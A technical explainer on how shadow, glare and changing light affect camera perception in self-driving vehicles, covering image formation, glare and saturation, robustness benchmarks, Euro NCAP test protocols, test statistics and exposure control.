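# Making camera perception in self-driving vehicles robust to shadow, glare and changing light

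## What shadow, glare and changing light do to a camera image

Camera perception is the part of a self-driving vehicle's software that turns images into a description of the road, including where the lane runs, what is drivable, and whether the shape ahead is a cyclist or a bin. Neural networks now do most of this work. A network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are set by training, usually on images that people have labelled, and it applies the regularities in those images to new ones. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021), in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions*, call the camera irreplaceable among a vehicle's sensors and also one of the most vulnerable. Much of that vulnerability comes from light, because a camera depends on the light already in the scene, unlike lidar, which measures distance with its own laser pulses.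 The same stretch of road therefore produces different images at noon, under trees, against a low sun and under streetlights.

Engineers can change the lens and sensor, process the image before it reaches the network, or change how the network is trained. Which of these could work depends on how the light changed the pixel values, and shadow changes them quite differently from glare.

### From light to pixel value

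Illumination is the light falling on a scene, with its intensity, colour and direction. Reflectance is the share of that light that a surface sends back at each wavelength. It belongs to the material, so dry asphalt has the same reflectance at noon and at dusk. Behind the lens, each pixel sits under a colour filter (normally red, green or blue) and responds more strongly to some wavelengths than to others. Maddern, Stewart and colleagues, in *Illumination Invariant Imaging*, combine these quantities in one equation, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

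p = g · ∫ E(λ) · S(λ) · F(λ) dλ

Here p is the pixel value, E the spectrum of the light, S the reflectance and F the colour response of the sensor. The factor g combines the intensity of the light and the angle at which it strikes the surface. The integral adds up the product of E, S and F over all wavelengths λ. *Learning deep illumination-robust features from multispectral filter array images* (2024) uses the same integral and notes that it omits losses in the lens, exposure time and the rounding of the result to a digital value.

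The manufacturer knows F and the sensor measures p, but E and S are unknown and enter only as a product. Weak light on pale concrete can therefore give the same pixel value as strong light on dark asphalt, and one pixel is not enough to distinguish them.

The equation is much easier to handle if we assume that each filter passes only a single wavelength. The integral then reduces to p = g · E · S, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with one term for intensity and angle, one for the colour of the light and one for the material. Maddern and colleagues make this assumption but concede that it is unrealistic for most sensors. They cite earlier results in which it still worked tolerably with filters 60 to 100 nanometres wide. Describing a lighting change as "multiplying a channel" also relies on this assumption.

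Up to this point the image is linear, meaning that its values are proportional to the light received. The camera's image signal processor then turns it into a finished picture. *RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) lists the typical steps: filling in the two colours that each pixel's filter blocked, white balance, noise reduction, tone mapping and conversion to a standard colour space. This processing loses information, and manufacturers tune it for human viewers. Most networks still train on finished pictures because far more of them are available. The paper compares ImageNet, a standard training collection of over a million finished images, with a linear-image data set of 4,259.

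### Multiplying, adding and clipping

A worn lane marking and the asphalt beside it might have linear pixel values of 0.30 and 0.10, on a scale where 1.00 is the most the sensor can record. Their contrast is the difference divided by the sum, (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.50. The table shows how four changes affect this pair, using invented but plausible amounts for each change.

| Change | Effect on linear values | Marking | Asphalt | Contrast |
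|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Intensity halves | every channel × 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Light turns bluer | red × 0.5, blue × 1.5 | red 0.15, blue 0.45 | red 0.05, blue 0.15 | 0.50 in each channel |
| Veiling glare | 0.40 added everywhere | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Saturation (light 12 times stronger) | everything above 1.00 becomes 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A change of intensity is usually easy to correct, because dividing every pixel by the same number reverses it, and ratios between neighbouring pixels stay the same. This fails in very dark regions, where noise hides the signal. In *ISETHDR*, a physics-based simulation of driving scenes (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024), a camera with pixels of 1 to 3 micrometres and a 16-millisecond exposure catches only a few dozen photons per pixel across large parts of a night scene. Photon counts fluctuate by about the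 square root of their average, so a count of 36 has an uncertainty of about 6. Brightening the image afterwards amplifies the noise along with the signal, so it can't turn a night image into a day image.

Shadow changes the colour of the light as well as its intensity, because sun and sky together light the open road while skylight alone lights the shaded part. *Pixel-wise Orthogonal Decomposition for Color Illumination Invariant and Shadow-free Image*, a 2014 paper on removing shadows, starts from this split. In *Log NeRF*, a study of 3D reconstruction from video, Chen, Verma and Maxwell (2025) express the split as I = R · (A + γD), where R is the reflectance, A the ambient light, D the direct light, and γ the fraction of direct light that arrives, from 0 in full shadow to 1 in full sun. The formula covers only matt reflection, so it does not describe a wet road that mirrors the sky.

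Suppose the skylight is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 in red, green and blue, and the direct sun adds 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. Moving from sun into shadow then divides red by 10, green by 6.3 and blue by only 3.4, so a grey road turns dark and bluish. These factors are the same for the marking and the asphalt, because the reflectance R cancels in the ratio of sunlit to shaded values. Chen and colleagues point out that, in logarithms, every material under the same sun and sky shifts by the same amount in the same direction.

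An obstacle that casts a shadow usually blocks some of the sky too. *Physics-based Shadow Image Decomposition for Shadow Removal* (2020) accounts for this by relating a surface's lit and shaded values in each color channel as lit value = w × shaded value + b, where w makes up for the missing skylight and b is the camera's response to direct light. Unlike the light added by glare, b consists of sunlight reflected by the surface itself, so it is larger for paler surfaces and preserves their contrast with darker ones.

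A computation can in principle undo a shadow by multiplying each channel by the right factor, but it must first determine which pixels lie in shadow and how deeply, since γ takes every value between 0 and 1 along a soft edge. The factors are also approximate, because real filters pass a broad range of wavelengths. In *Improved Mapping Between Illuminations and Sensors for RAW Images*, Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues (2025) photographed 18 indoor scenes with four cameras under as many as 390 different lights. They explain that one gain per channel guarantees correct values only for greys and whites. Other colours need a full 3×3 matrix, in which each corrected channel is calculated from all three original channels. One gain per channel therefore works better for road surfaces, which are mostly grey, than for traffic signs, brake lights and coloured clothing.

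The colour of daylight varies mainly along a single line, which makes the colour problem smaller. Physicists describe this variation by colour temperature, the temperature in kelvin of an ideal glowing body whose light has the same colour. Maddern and colleagues give a range of 4,000 K at deep sunset to 25,000 K for blue sky. Sodium streetlights and white LED headlamps do not behave like glowing bodies, so a correction based on that line is not justified at night.

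### Glare and the limits of the sensor

Glare is strong light from the sun, headlights or a reflection that saturates part of an image or spreads stray light over it. This stray light, called veiling glare, scatters in the lens or windscreen and lands on pixels that should not receive it. *Toward Flare-Free Images* (Kotp and Torki, 2023) describes veiling glare as a foggy region around bright sources that lowers local contrast. The paper distinguishes it from streaks, which come from dust and scratches, and from polygon-shaped ghosts, which come from reflections between lens elements.

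A veil of 0.40 raises the lane marking from 0.30 to 0.70 and the asphalt from 0.10 to 0.50. The difference is still 0.20, but the sum is now 1.20, so the contrast drops to 0.17. The marking was three times as bright as the asphalt and is now 1.4 times as bright. No later multiplication restores the old ratio, and taking logarithms, which is useful against shadow, does not help here.

Subtracting the veiling glare would restore the image if we knew how much glare reached each pixel. In *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007), Talvala, Adams and colleagues modelled the problem for consumer cameras as r = Ls, where s is the image a glare-free camera would record, r is the actual recording, and the matrix L specifies how much light meant for each pixel leaks to every other. If L is known, one can solve for s. They tried a simplified version and ran into two difficulties. The pattern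 of leakage varied across the field of view in size, shape and even colour, so no single correction fitted the whole image. Strong glare also left little of the sensor's precision for the scene. Where glare is 15 times the true signal, only one sixteenth of the recorded value comes from the scene, which leaves 16 of the 256 steps in an 8-bit value, or 4 bits.

McCann Imaging's *Glare Spread Function (GSF)* quotes ISO 9358, the standard for measuring glare, as ruling out any calculation of scene light from camera response. It also criticizes glare-removal papers for judging their results by eye without comparing them with measured light. Talvala and colleagues can reduce a moderate veil of glare enough to improve a picture, but they don't claim that software recovers the true light values behind a strong one, so their position is close to the standard's. *How to deal with glare for improved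 perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggests borrowing methods from haze removal, since haze also adds unwanted light to the scene.

The camera's processing makes the veil harder to subtract. Chen and colleagues approximate the standard encoding of finished pictures by raising linear values to the power 1/2.2. That turns the marking's 0.30 into 0.58 and the asphalt's 0.10 into 0.35, while the veiled values become 0.85 and 0.73. The veil now adds 0.27 to the marking and 0.38 to the asphalt, so subtracting the same number from both leaves an error. A multiplication is easier to correct because it remains a single factor across the picture (0.5 becomes 0.73), although real tone curves are more complicated than a single power.

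A pixel is saturated when it has reached its maximum value. Both patches in the last row of the table have a value of 1.00, as would anything brighter. The recording no longer contains the difference between them, so no formula can recover it, and any value that software fills in is a guess based on the surroundings.

How soon this happens depends on the camera's dynamic range, the ratio between the brightest and darkest light it can record in one image. Koren (2018), in *Measuring the impact of flare light on Dynamic Range*, defines the range as running from the point where signal equals noise up to saturation. Engineers state it in decibels, as 20 · log10 of the ratio, so 60 dB means 1,000 to 1 and 120 dB means 1,000,000 to 1. Imatest's *Making Dynamic Range Measurements Robust Against Flare Light* puts the best recent sensors at 150 dB, roughly 30 million to 1. Liu and colleagues find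 that lamps in a night scene can be five orders of magnitude (100 dB) brighter than the dark areas next to them.

On paper, a modern sensor has more than enough dynamic range for a road at night, but the lens reduces the range the camera can capture. Koren notes that complete cameras rarely approach the 120 dB of their sensors, because stray light fills in the dark areas. Talvala and colleagues estimated by simulation that their better camera, combining several exposures, could span nearly 20 stops (doublings of light, so about 120 dB) with only a point of light in view, but 9 stops (about 54 dB) with a bright area covering half the view. A longer exposure does not help, because, as McCann Imaging stresses, the fraction of added glare is the same at every exposure.

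Liu and colleagues show that glare and saturation can together hide part of a rider at night. They compared photographs from a phone camera with simulated night scenes in which a cyclist or motorcyclist rides in front of oncoming headlights. Raising the exposure from 5 milliseconds at first made the riders easier to see, but at 40 milliseconds the headlight flare had spread and saturated so much of the image that it hid a significant part of them.

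### What the network has to do with the image

One or more perception networks use the camera image for several tasks. Object detection finds cars, pedestrians and signs and draws a rectangle around each. Segmentation gives every pixel a class such as road, pavement or sky. Lane finding traces the markings, and localisation finds the vehicle's position, often by matching the image against a stored map. Shadow can disturb all these tasks because its edge appears in the image as a sharp boundary that isn't on the road itself. Glare removes real boundaries from the image.

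The usual score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct labelling assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it. If a network marks 100 pixels as road, 100 really are road, and 80 coincide, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. The average over all classes is the mIoU, given on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. In detection, a predicted rectangle typically counts as correct when its class is right and its IoU with the true rectangle passes a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted rectangles that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Average precision summarizes the trade-off between the two in one number, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that number over classes.

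A network learns whatever features separate the classes in its training examples. If road is always mid-grey in those examples, brightness and colour identify it well, and nothing in training pushes the network towards better clues. In *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024) trained a common segmentation network on daytime images from German streets. It reached an IoU of 0.75 on similar images and 0.24 on 50 night images from Swiss cities. The same design, trained on simulated scenes that included night, did worse on the real daytime images (0.50) but better on the night ones (0.31). These results concern darkness, not shadow or glare, and the night images came from a different data set, so light may not explain the whole drop.

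Robustness means that accuracy falls little when the light changes. Invariance is a stricter property, which requires that the network's internal representation of the scene does not change at all. A network can be robust without being invariant if, for example, it represents sunlit and shaded asphalt differently but labels both as road. Invariance also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a network that labelled every pixel as sky would be invariant. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues measured the two separately. To measure invariance, they computed the overlap between the network's predictions on an original image and on an altered copy, ignoring the correct labels. This tests the output as a stand-in for the representation. The overlap was 0.74 when they cut the average brightness to 0.6 of the original, and 0.37 under the worst of five simulated coloured lights, though some of those lights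 were more saturated than any likely to occur on a road.

Fixed normalisation tries to remove the effects of lighting before the network receives the image, using a formula that is not learned from training data. One well-known version combines the logarithms of the three colour channels so that the colour of daylight cancels out. The method needs no examples of difficult light, but it corrects only the changes its formula describes. A formula that assumes lighting multiplies each channel cannot correct veiling glare, which adds light to the image, or recover the detail lost in clipped pixels.

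Learned invariance makes the network insensitive to lighting without altering the image. It does this through the choice of training images, or through a training objective that penalises different responses to the same scene under different lighting. It can cover effects that nobody has a usable equation for, such as glare, as long as the training images contain them or a good enough imitation of them.

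## Measuring how much lighting changes cost

Hernández-Cámara and colleagues compared day and night images taken in different cities. To measure how much the light alone degrades perception, a tester has to change the light while keeping the road, the objects and the camera the same. This is hard to do outdoors, where traffic moves and testers can't control the sunlight.

### Designing the test

A test starts from a list of the lighting conditions the vehicle must handle, described in terms that testers can measure or set. "Low sun" is too vague, because a sun 10 degrees above the horizon can ruin the image when it is ahead of the vehicle but may do no harm when it is behind. The date, time and place determine the sun's height and bearing, so a team can schedule its drives to get the conditions it needs.

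| Condition | What to vary | Main effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | height above the horizon, bearing relative to the direction of travel | veiling glare, saturation |
| Shadow edges | object casting the shadow, softness of the edge, angle to the lane | false boundaries, darker and bluer patches |
| Tunnel exit | brightness outside, speed, time since the exit | saturation until the camera adjusts its exposure |
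| Wet-road reflection | amount of water, position of the sun or lamp | bright streaks that cover the markings |
| Oncoming headlights | distance, sideways offset, low or high beam | glare next to very dark areas |

Crash records help in deciding which conditions to test most. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, consulted the American and British national crash databases, and both list shadows and dazzling reflections among the causes of accidents. None of the studies discussed below includes tunnel exits.

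Each difficult image then needs a matching image of the same scene in ordinary light. The tester counts the objects that the network found only in ordinary light and those it found only in difficult light, since gains in one place can hide losses in another. The camera's automatic exposure should stay on during capture because it will also react to the light when the vehicle is in use.

Averages can hide a serious loss. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians in ordinary light and 60% against a low sun, and one test image in ten has a low sun. Its overall recall is still 91.5%. Averaging over classes has the same effect. If the IoU for riders falls from 0.60 to 0.20 and the other 18 classes don't change, the mIoU falls by only 0.02. The report should therefore give a separate result for each combination of condition and class, and the number of objects used to calculate it.

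Distance matters too, because a vehicle can't use a detection that comes too late. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, built their test around the distance a vehicle needs to stop at a stop sign:

stopping distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 48 km/h (30 mph), with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The detectors have to detect the sign with high confidence before the vehicle reaches that distance and keep detecting it afterwards, since a lapse could make the vehicle stop braking.

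A wet road makes signs harder to recognise because it reflects the sun and streetlights into the camera and roughly doubles the distance at which the vehicle must recognise them. Vassilev and colleagues used the dry-road distance for their rainy scenes too, so their test is too lenient in rain.

### Where the test images can come from

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real images of the same place | the loss with a real camera in real light | other things change along with the light |
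| Artificial image changes | how the network reacts to one exactly known change | the change comes after the sensor has recorded the image |
| Simulator | the same scene in any light, and how the vehicle then drives | rendered light may differ from real light |
| Track test | how the complete vehicle performs, including its brakes | few conditions, and no sun on demand |

Teams usually collect real image pairs by driving one route at different hours and matching the images by position. Parked cars, pedestrians and leaves will differ between drives, so the comparison is most reliable for fixed features such as the road surface, signs and buildings. Anything that moves needs new labels in every image.

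Ordinary collections of driving images rarely allow this comparison. Zhang and colleagues checked eight well-known sets of real lane images and found that only three covered shadow or reflection, and only partly. One of the three, CULane, has more than 130,000 images, many with heavy traffic or strong glare, but a glare image from one street can't be paired with a clear image from another.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two small robot vehicles on a model road under adjustable lamps that cast shadows. The first, steered by a conventional lane detector, completed 32 of 40 runs without a collision on the clean road and 9 of 40 on the altered one. The second, controlled by a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and answers in text), completed 23 and 4. The altered-road totals also include runs over textured patches that imitated road damage, so they do not measure the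 effect of shadow alone.

### Do artificial changes predict driving failures?

Software can darken or tint thousands of images in minutes, and the existing labels stay valid because nothing in the scene has moved. But a performance loss measured on these images may not predict how the vehicle will drive. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, compared 32 kinds of image change at five strengths each. They set the top strength just below the point where they could no longer make out the scene.

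They applied the changes to two networks, SegFormer and DAVE-2. SegFormer labels the pixels of rendered street scenes, while DAVE-2 turns the camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. DAVE-2 drove ten test roads at five strengths of each change, for 50 runs per change in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

| Image change | SegFormer, mean IoU | Udacity, runs completed | Donkey Car, runs completed |
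|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness | 0.66 | 92% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Conversion to grey | 0.66 | 66% | 88% |
| Fog effect | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Changing the contrast did not affect the segmentation score, but 24 of the 50 Donkey Car runs failed. Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) ruined the segmentation but barely affected the driving. A team that ranked the dangers by segmentation loss would have focused on noise and missed the danger from contrast changes.

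The comparison is flawed, though, because the scores in the table come from different networks doing different jobs on different images. DAVE-2 may be sensitive to contrast, and testing its steering commands on still images might have revealed that without any driving. So the study is good evidence against using one network's image score to predict another network's driving, but much weaker evidence against image tests in general.

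Results also differ between the simulators, although DAVE-2 has the same design in both and was trained separately for each. Lambertenghi and colleagues think vehicle physics explains why there were more failures overall in Udacity, but DAVE-2 did far worse in Donkey Car when contrast changed, so physics can't fully explain the difference.

None of the 32 changes adds a cast shadow or a visible light source. The fog effect comes closest to veiling glare because it lowers contrast. At its highest strength, it cut the segmentation score to 0.29. But it only imitates the look of glare, because the software alters the finished image, not the light reaching the sensor.

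Lambertenghi and colleagues also used scenes in which the simulator itself changed the light. SegFormer performed at least as well in the other conditions as in sunshine, scoring 0.66 in sunshine, 0.67 in the morning and under cloud, and 0.69 at sunset. DAVE-2, on a new set of roads, completed 64% of its runs in ordinary light, 57% at dawn and 21% under moonlight or starlight. The paper gives 5% for the darkest sky, but this is probably a misprint. It lists only seven failures there, and every other row is consistent with 14 runs, which would make the completion rate 50%. These results concern the time of day and darkness, and none isolates the effect of glare.

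### Lane markings under shadow and reflection

The most detailed figures for shadow come from LanEvil++, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It contains 94 scenes and 14 kinds of disturbance. Four of these are shadows, cast by streetlight poles, fences, railings and overhead wires. Sunlight passing between the bars of a railing leaves bright stripes on the road that look much like lane markings. Another three disturbances are reflections from the sun, streetlights and other vehicles. The rest are road damage and traffic that hides the markings.

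The benchmark includes the undisturbed scene for each disturbance, so a tester can subtract the score on altered images from the score on clean ones. The shadow part has 2,051 clean images and 6,441 altered ones, and the reflection part has 4,600 clean and 17,000 altered. Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean images from the simulator, then measured their accuracy and F1 scores. Accuracy is the share of lane points placed within 20 pixels of the correct position. The F1 score combines precision and recall for whole lanes, and counts a lane as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct. The table gives the average loss over the seven detectors, in percentage points.

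| Disturbance | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Traffic hiding the markings | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Zhang and colleagues call shadow the most disruptive factor, but this is true for accuracy and not for F1. The accuracy difference between shadow and reflection also depends on one detector, BezierLaneNet, which lost 9.5 points to shadow and 5.9 to reflection. Five of the seven detectors lost more to reflection on both measures. It is unclear which of the two does more harm, but both clearly do more than traffic or worn asphalt.

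The loss depends heavily on how severe the disturbance is. Across all four groups, the mildest of five levels lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and the most severe by 19.1. The corresponding F1 losses were 6.9 and 33.9 points. Even if the three middle levels were no worse than the mildest, an equal mix of all five would lower accuracy by 5.8 points. The published average is 5.3, so it probably leans towards mild cases.

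In a small trial with 100 images per combination, Zhang and colleagues combined two disturbances in the same scene and concluded that the combination does more damage than either alone. Their figures for shadow with reflection don't support this. GANet, the detector they used, lost 9.2 points with both present, compared with 9.6 for shadow alone and 10.0 for reflection alone in the main test. The trial and the main test used different images, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the losses are additive.

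The size of a loss in LanEvil++ is at best a rough guide to the loss on real roads, but comparisons between conditions within it are more trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues trained another detector, LaneATT, only on their simulated images and tested it on three real collections. Its F1 was 5 to 7 points below that of the same detector trained on real images, which is a fairly small gap. Detectors trained on real images lost much more when tested on simulated ones, scoring 21 to 48 points lower on LanEvil++ than on their own test sets. The disturbances account for part of that loss, but such a large fall suggests that the rendered roads also differ in appearance from the real roads used in training.

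The benchmark also tests vision-language models that answer questions about the scene. Shadow lowered the scores of four such models by only 0.6 points on average. ChatGPT assigned the scores by comparing the models' answers with the expected ones. The small drop does not establish that the models cope with shadow, since an answer can read well even when the model has the lane wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested another such model, LMDrive, in a closed loop, where each steering command determines what the camera sees next. They counted a failure when the vehicle strayed sideways by more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds. LMDrive failed in 77.5% of cases with disturbances and 11.25% without. The 77.5% covers all four groups of disturbance, with two scenes from each. In one case with a disturbance, the striped shadow of a railing led LMDrive off the road.

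### Stop signs against a low sun

Vassilev and colleagues also used CARLA, to simulate one vehicle approaching one stop sign at 30 mph. They ran five object detectors on each image and averaged their confidence that a stop sign was present, counting any value below 0.20 as zero. A scenario passed if the average reached 0.75 before the vehicle was within its stopping distance of the sign, 25.55 metres. The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun bearing with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 used finer steps and more extreme values.

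Among the weather settings, fog and sun height had the most effect. However, the lowest sun height in the first set was −10 degrees, which is below the horizon. The sun height finding is therefore about darkness and doesn't show that a low sun shining into the lens is harmful.

One case in the second set is labelled severe sun glare. The sun is straight ahead, again at −10 degrees, and the stop sign's contrast, texture and colour have been altered. Average confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40, a clear failure. But the same altered sign in clear weather, with the sun 75 degrees up, also scored about 0.40. Closer in, at 16.55 metres, the scores were 0.40 with the low sun and 0.42 with the high one. The altered sign is enough to explain the failure, and these figures provide no evidence that glare made it worse.

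Measuring the glare would require testing both the unaltered and the altered sign under a high sun and under a sun a few degrees above the horizon. It would also require a simulator that calculates how light scatters in the lens, as the night-driving simulation by Liu and colleagues does for headlights. Vassilev and colleagues concede that CARLA's images are not photorealistic and that its weather effects are simplified.

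A complete grid of their scenarios grows quickly. Five settings with three levels each give 243 combinations, four degrees of obstruction raise that to 972, and a sixth three-level setting would triple it to 2,916. They suggest drawing scenarios at random instead, or searching near those where the detectors already perform poorly.

Such a search can also look for the most harmful shadow. Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), chose the shape and position of a shadow on a traffic sign to make a network misread the sign. They succeeded with 98% of the signs in an American test collection and 90% in a German one. A shadow alone can therefore change how a network reads a sign, but these success rates don't measure how often a branch or a lamp post casts such a shadow. A test report should list worst-case results separately from the loss of performance under ordinary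 shadows.

### What Euro NCAP tests

Track tests use a real car, and the ones most visible to buyers in Europe come from Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars. Euro NCAP used to test automatic braking mostly under favourable conditions. Its current *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), in force since January 2026, adds "robustness layers", its term for variations on the standard scenarios. Palao, Schram and colleagues write in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that the aim is to reward systems that work consistently under realistic variation.

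*Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, by Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, explains how the scheme works. For the standard scenarios, the manufacturer predicts how its car will perform at each combination of speed and impact position. Euro NCAP awards points for the predictions and checks a random selection of them on the track. The robustness layers extend the assessment to other conditions. Some layers vary the target's movement or the driver's behaviour, and the manufacturer generally has to support these with track tests. Others make the scene harder to perceive, and for these the manufacturer can often use data from public roads.

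Euro NCAP's lighting conditions are darkness (1 lux, far dimmer than a lit street), sun glare and headlight glare. They don't include cast shadows. The manufacturer claims a certain performance under one of these conditions, and the laboratory checks the claim. Poor performance under glare can lower a car's rating but can't prevent its sale, because Euro NCAP doesn't approve cars for sale.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies two glare tests that the laboratory must run on the track, both at night with the streetlights on. A car stands in the oncoming lane with its low beams lit, and a pedestrian dummy crosses 1.5 to 2.5 metres in front of that car, from the near side of the road in one test and from the far side in the other. The car under test therefore has to detect a person against headlights, a task similar to detecting the riders in Liu and colleagues'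 simulated night scenes.

The document has no track set-up for sun glare, so that claim rests on road data. This is understandable, since a laboratory can't choose the sun's height and bearing for a test, but the outcome then depends on which drives the manufacturer collected and how it counted failures. For lane departure, the document varies only the positions of the vehicles and includes no lighting condition, although LanEvil++ suggests that shadows and reflections are a real problem for finding lanes.

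Perez and colleagues measured how the track-testable layers affect a sensor before any braking decision. They fitted a car with a production-grade front camera and a long-range radar, and drove it towards a target car while satellite positioning recorded the true distance to within 2 centimetres. For each 10-metre band of distance, they calculated how often each sensor detected the target and how far off its position and speed estimates were. At night, the camera detected the target less often and misjudged its distance and speed more. The radar was hardly affected, as it sends out its own signal. Illumination had the largest effect of the layers they tested.

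The result applies to one camera in darkness. They did not test sun glare, and they left out the layers that Euro NCAP assesses on public roads. They conclude that manufacturers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning the control software, without more accurate sensors. That seems fair for the layers that change a target's speed or starting position. It fits badly with their finding that the camera often failed to detect the car at all at night. Tuning the brakes cannot make up for a missed detection unless another sensor detects the car.

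### How many approaches are enough

Suppose a team drives towards a hazard 300 times in low sun and the system recognises it every time. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. This falls to 5% when p is 0.0099, so the test supports, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives nearly the same answer (3/300 = 0.01), and works well whenever the number of trials is large.

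A single failure in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The team would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. The limit also applies only to the mix of roads, sun angles and weather that the team sampled. If the sun was well off to one side in most of the drives, the results provide little evidence about driving straight into it.

All of this assumes that the approaches are independent, and repeated runs of one scene are not. If the team made 30 runs at each of ten places, and all runs at a place succeeded or failed together, the team would really have ten observations, and the limit would be 26%. In practice, the limit falls between that figure and the one for 300 independent runs. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of runs, m the number per place and ρ the correlation between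 runs at the same place. With ρ = 0.2, the 300 runs count as about 44 independent ones, and the limit is about 7%. Video frames are an even poorer substitute for independent approaches, because ten seconds of a single approach at 30 frames per second yields 300 of them.

The same caution applies to the published tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues made 50 runs for each image change, covering ten roads. Zhang and colleagues repeated each of their eight closed-loop scenes five times, and only two of the scenes involved shadow. In their first set, Vassilev and colleagues varied one approach to one sign nearly a thousand times. This is a good way to find out what the detectors are sensitive to, but it can't yield a failure rate for stop signs in general, which requires approaches from many different roads and days.

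## Protecting the image from glare at capture

When a detector misses pedestrians against a low sun in a test, engineers first have to find out whether the camera recorded them. If the pixels showing the pedestrians were saturated, neither a normalisation formula nor a better-trained network can recover them.

Partial saturation also causes errors in later steps. Suppose a pixel should read 1.4 in red, 1.0 in green and 0.7 in blue, but the sensor cannot record values above 1.0. The ratio of red to blue drops from 2.0 to about 1.4, and a formula based on colour ratios will compute the wrong colour with no sign of an error. So the camera has to keep as much of the scene as possible below saturation before normalisation starts.

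### Lens, coating and windscreen

Veiling glare mixes with light from the scene before the sensor records anything, so the optics are the first place to reduce it. An uncoated glass surface reflects about 4% of the light that hits it, and light that bounces between surfaces lands in the wrong part of the image. Anti-reflective coatings reduce these reflections. But according to *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, vehicle cameras typically use simple lenses without such coatings because of cost and size constraints. Plastic and painted parts inside the camera also reflect light, so a good coating still leaves some glare.

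A hood blocks light from sources outside the picture, but if the sun is in the picture, the hood can't block it without also blocking part of the road. *Learning Latent Transmission and Glare Maps for Lens Veiling Glare Removal* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about baffles, the light-blocking barriers inside a lens.

Many forward cameras look through the windscreen, where dirt, scratches and water scatter light before it reaches the lens. Lens coatings don't prevent this scattering, so the glass in front of the camera has to be kept clean. When scattered light reaches the sensor, areas that should be black turn grey, most strongly near the light source.

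### Setting the exposure for the detector

Exposure control is used to limit both saturation in bright areas and noise in dark ones. A pixel's value is roughly the light reaching it multiplied by the exposure time and the gain (electronic amplification), up to the sensor's maximum. A common controller adjusts the exposure until the average pixel value is half the maximum.

Suppose a tunnel wall fills 80% of the image and the exit, 50 times as bright, fills the other 20%. A controller that aims for an average brightness of one half stops adjusting when the wall is at 0.375 and the exit is completely saturated, so the image shows none of the vehicles in the exit. Keeping the exit below saturation would darken the wall to 0.02. *Optimize-at-Capture* (2026) documents the same failure in a camera that measures a driver's pulse. The dark roof and rear seats made the controller lengthen the exposure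 until the driver's face was saturated.

*Gradient-based Camera Exposure Control for Outdoor Mobile Platforms* (2017) chooses the exposure that brings out the most detail, measured by differences between neighbouring pixels. In *Neural Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, Onzon, Mannan and Heide (2021) trained the exposure controller together with the object detector. The controller sets the exposure for the next frame using brightness histograms of the whole image and of 58 smaller sections, along with some of the detector's internal features. During training, they simulated ordinary captures from high-dynamic-range recordings, started from a wrong exposure, and adjusted the controller according to the detector's errors on the following frame.

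In simulation, each test started with the exposure too high or too low by a fixed factor. With an error of 1.5 times, the learned controller reached an mAP of 34.0, a gradient-based controller 31.7 and average metering 30.9. With a tenfold error, the scores were 33.4, 22.9 and 26.8. The gradient-based controller fell well behind average metering after the larger error, perhaps because a saturated area has no differences in brightness for it to use.

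They then mounted two cameras side by side in a car and drove through European cities and tunnels in daytime, swapping the cameras between the two systems on the second day. The learned controller scored 32.4 and average metering 28.8, a gain of 3.6 points. The paper's headline gain of 6.6 points comes from the tenfold error in simulation. The road result covers ordinary daylight as well as rapid changes of light, so it doesn't measure the effect of glare alone.

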